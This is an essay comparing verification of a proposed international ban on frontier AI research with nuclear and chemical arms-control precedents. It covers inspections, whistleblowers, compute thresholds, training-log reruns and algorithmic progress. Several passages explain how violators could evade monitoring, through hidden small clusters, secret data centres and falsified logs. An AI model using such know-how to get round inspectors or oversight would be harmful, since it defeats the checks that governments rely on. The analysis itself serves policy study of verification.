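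To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Any party could request a challenge inspection, but the agreement's executive council would have to approve it by consensus. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself, much as a permanent member of the Security Council can under the Biological Weapons Convention. The test ban treaty gives no state such a veto.

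### The precedents for a research ban

Most of the precedents Scher and colleagues cite for restricting research are about secrecy. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government stop inventors from publishing or using certain inventions. Export rules restricted cryptography until 1996. These laws show that a government can keep knowledge from others, but the American government did nuclear weapons research itself throughout. They are weak evidence that it could stop its own scientists from doing research, or prove to a rival that it had.

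Two other precedents are closer. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed to guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. No government had to prove to an enemy that it was complying. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists. A ban on AI research would also leave many experts unemployed, and paying them to do something else might remove one reason to join a secret project.

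The draft also cites the IAEA's Additional Protocol as a precedent for interviewing researchers, but the Protocol does not list interviews among the activities for visits to declared research sites. The inspections in Iraq are a better precedent, although Iraq accepted them only after losing a war. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff.

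That paper lists 28 ways to verify a ban or strengthen confidence in it. The table groups them by target and adds the closest historical case.

| Target | Number | Examples | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | Biopreparat and Iraq |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Law No. 25 in occupied Germany |
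| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and of the work AI models are doing | Telemetry exchange |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Protecting algorithms, keeping AI that can do AI research from spreading | Nuclear secrecy laws |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most useful against covert projects, and automated review against declared organisations. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy verification would be overall. Several methods do not yet work well enough to use. Others have existed for decades without a real trial. For example, no state has ever used its right to a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

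### Small experiments and large training runs

AI researchers usually test an idea in a small experiment first. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. About half of those innovations had needed fewer than eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ operations.

An H100 can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Eight of them running at 40 per cent of that rate would finish 10²¹ operations in under four days. The chips and their cooling would draw perhaps 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. The draft agreement would let people own 16 H100s without monitoring, so the equipment for a prohibited experiment would be legal.

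This early, small-scale work resembles the laboratory research that the ABM Treaty's negotiators did not restrict because satellites could not detect it. Researchers later test ideas in much larger runs, because many that succeed in small experiments fail in big ones, and some show their value only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to describe a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher with a small cluster might discard it as a minor improvement.

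A training run of 10²⁵ operations over 90 days would take about 3,200 H100s and roughly 4.5 megawatts. Like a missile test, it needs expensive equipment and gives its owner confidence that a design works. The chips also come from a very narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could therefore start looking for a large cluster before anyone had switched it on.

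The comparison with a missile test is also weaker because, from outside, a data centre used to train a prohibited model may look like one used to answer customers' questions. Satellite images can show the building and its cooling equipment, but someone has to examine the chips or their records to learn what the chips are doing.

A large training run, if it succeeds, also produces a working model that the developer can copy within hours. A nuclear test destroys the device and a missile test uses up the missile, so the state must still build an arsenal. Daley points out that a system that detects a run only after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. Inspectors would have to detect the run while it was under way, whereas a government that detected a missile test usually had years before the missile entered service.

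### What happens as algorithms improve

A missile that flies 10,000 km has to reach about 7 km per second whatever its design, but there is no known fixed minimum for the computation needed to reach a given level of AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by two-thirds every year. The next table applies that rate to a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train, assuming the same 40 per cent efficiency as before.

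| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Years until a 10²⁶ run shrinks to this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | about 32,000 | 0 |
| 10²⁵ operations | about 3,200 | 2.1 |
| 10²⁴, the draft's ban | about 320 | 4.2 |
| 10²², the draft's monitoring threshold | about 3 | 8.4 |

In a little over four years, a developer could legally train a model as capable as one that now takes a hundred times the permitted computation. After eight years, three chips would be enough to train that model, and the training run that serves as the "test" would again fit inside a laboratory.

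Recent figures suggest that the problem is already serious. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves and reveals three very powerful internal models").

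In *backslashN's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computation. Another user replied that the statement covered most of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest might have needed more computation. Even so, outsiders had overestimated the size of the cluster they would have to look for. A run of 10²⁵ operations would still exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴, but with much less room for error than outsiders had thought.

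The figures also strengthen the case for restricting research, because a limit on chips alone would soon stop working. Scher guesses that a ban would cut advanced AI research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level. If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the yearly progress, the 4.2 years in the table would become 42. Both the guess and the assumption that progress scales with effort are speculative, and a state that broke the ban would also be the most likely to keep its researchers working.

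Researchers still need computing power to find better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of it slows research. The comparison with testing therefore holds best for ideas that only a large run can confirm, and fails for those that a small team can check on a few chips and combine later.

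An agreement could instead limit the result of training. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). More chips and better algorithms both reduce this loss, so limiting it would cover progress that a cap on computation misses.

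Kaplan welcomed the idea but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out the later stage of training, in which a model learns by trial and error to write code and solve problems, so a developer could hold the loss steady and still improve the model. Outsiders would also need access to the model to measure its loss. 机器之心 pointed out that Kaplan's chart included three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had never released.

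### Telemetry and training logs

Scher and colleagues cite START's exchange of missile telemetry as a precedent for making the owners of AI chips declare what they run. Both kinds of record show what happened during an expensive event, and in both cases the party under inspection controls the instruments.

But a missile broadcast its telemetry, so the other side could compare the official tape with its own recording. Inspectors would have no such recording for a data centre, which does not broadcast its calculations. They could compare its logs with its electricity use and network traffic, but these are much cruder evidence than an intercepted signal.

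The draft would also let inspectors rerun pieces of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Unlike START inspectors, they could therefore repeat part of the event. Suppose the owner has falsified 1 per cent of the entries and a rerun always exposes a false one. Inspectors who rerun 100 entries at random have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and rerunning 300 raises this to 95 per cent. These reruns would give strong evidence about the declared chips but none about chips in a secret building.

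To rerun the work, inspectors need the code and data, which may be the developer's most valuable secrets. START's negotiators could let each side withhold some data about its warheads while keeping the treaty's limits largely checkable. Under an agreement on AI research, however, inspectors would need to see the algorithm, which is also what the developer would want to keep secret.

An AI system might help by reading the code inside the developer's building and reporting only whether it contained a prohibited method, much as "blinded" instruments report only chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The developer would have to trust the system to keep its secrets, and the inspectors would have to trust it not to miss anything. Scher adds that the inspectors would also need proof that the system had reviewed the right code every time.

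Russia objected to a full exchange of telemetry under New START because it had more new missiles to reveal. A country that was ahead in AI could object to sharing its logs because it, too, would have more to reveal. Companies have begun exchanging data on a small scale, with Kaplan publishing Anthropic's loss figures in response to OpenAI's.

Anthropic has also gone further on its own by publishing *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would allow better checks than published figures alone, but Anthropic chose the measurements and could stop reporting them, a freedom neither government had under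 START.

### Definitions that have to change

The ABM Treaty's negotiators tried to cover weapons that did not yet exist, and the two governments later spent years arguing over the word "currently". A ban on AI research would face the same problem sooner, because methods change within months. The draft restricts training methods that would "significantly increase" a model's capabilities. Researchers often cannot know in advance whether a method will do this, and Scher accepts that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict.

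A hospital laboratory might discover how to train a system for reading X-rays with a tenth of the usual data. The draft permits the project because it is medical. But if the method also works on language models, the laboratory has made the kind of advance the agreement is meant to prevent. Unlike a vaccine researcher, whose work is lawful under the Biological Weapons Convention because of its purpose, these researchers could cause the harm without intending it.

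Scher and colleagues would let the technical body revise its definitions as methods change. This would avoid the problem with the Versailles list, which left out rockets, although an outdated rule is at least clear about what it covers. Revisable definitions would also let a small group of officials make research illegal at short notice, and the United States and China might disagree about every revision.

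The draft has a more practical rule for permitted training runs of medium size, which could use only methods that inspectors already knew and had approved. Inspectors would check whether the code departed from the approved list, without having to judge how important a new method was. They would still need to decide how much engineers could adjust a known method before it counted as new. The SALT II negotiators faced a similar question and allowed changes of up to 5 per cent in an old missile. Missile lengths are easy to compare, but there is no agreed scale for measuring the difference between two algorithms.

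Scher expects this review to be useful even against secret projects. A covert team could find a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would then want a large cluster to use it on. If inspectors watch all the large clusters, the team must either reveal the method or do without one. This is the strongest form of the comparison with missile testing, and it weakens as useful runs get smaller.

### Whistleblowers when AI does the research

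People who knew about the work exposed much of what inspectors missed at Biopreparat and in Iraq. Relying on such people might also work for AI research, which few can do at the highest level. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think only hundreds of people are critical. Intelligence agencies could keep track of a group that small.

A small group is also less likely to include someone who talks. Suppose each member of a secret project has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will report it that year is 63 per cent with 1,000 members and 5 per cent with 50. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, but its first important defector did not come until 15 years after its creation. Many of the staff, however, did not know what their work was for.

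AI systems are already replacing some of the researchers who might expose a secret project. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as AI doubling the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at the evaluation group METR, interpreted a METR investigation as evidence that the company had already crossed that threshold. If AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need chips and electricity but very few scientists.

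Rewards and asylum would not motivate a copy of an AI model, and a government could choose a model that followed its orders. One advantage, according to Scher, is that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than close monitoring of people. But inspectors could monitor only the systems running on chips they had found.

The best witnesses might then be the electricians, chip dealers and security guards who helped to set up a hidden data centre. They could report the building without knowing what was running inside it, so it makes sense that the draft's protections cover contractors and suppliers. In Iraq, foreign suppliers' records of growth medium helped to expose the biological programme. This approach could work well for a large data centre, but less well for a room with eight chips, which needs no unusual supplier.

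### Arguments over the comparison with arms control

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI by combining six largely independent methods, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. If one method failed, the others might still catch a violation. But much of the technology still has to be built and tested. Their optimism is well founded for large training runs, but they studied projects that use thousands of chips, so their findings provide little evidence about whether states could check experiments on eight chips.

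Daley objects that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. Better software can extract more information from a data centre's records, including how often a company runs experiments and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. The owner will then hand over less data, which leaves the other side less certain. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying that led the owner to withhold data.

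This loop appeared in the test ban talks, where each new doubt about detection became an argument for more inspections, which the Soviet Union saw as espionage. Negotiators in the INF talks broke the loop by limiting access to what the treaty required. Daley wants AI monitoring to follow the same principle and let the owner check exactly what information leaves the building. He notes that researchers have reduced information leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would withstand a hostile state.

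Daley also thinks the nuclear comparison is more useful for methods than for motives. The United States and the Soviet Union could accept limits partly because each could destroy the other regardless. If a lead in AI might become permanent, the leader has less reason to stop. He therefore analyses a more modest agreement, under which each country would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but could continue developing AI. This would reduce surprise without requiring anyone to verify a ban on research. It would not satisfy Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent superintelligence, not just be warned of it.

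Other critics reject the comparison altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against a treaty that counts "AI weapons", but a weaker one against the draft agreement, which would restrict the use of computing power and monitor chip factories, both on the institute's list. The argument is strongest on countries' motives, because a country that gave up better AI would also give up economic growth.

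Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* raises a more technical difficulty, which is that no measurement of a chip shows what an AI model will do. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had to distinguish banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s, which had an identical first stage, but they could do it with physical measurements. The difficulty matters most for agreements about how armies use AI. To verify a ban on research or large training runs, inspectors have to establish what people did, which is hard, but they do not have to predict a model's behaviour.

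Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology is in the dead zone, governments should limit behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, they could agree not to use AI for certain attacks, and watch for their effects. States would need fewer inspectors and expose fewer secrets, but they could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack on a power station, but it defeats the purpose of an agreement for those who fear that superintelligence could kill everyone.
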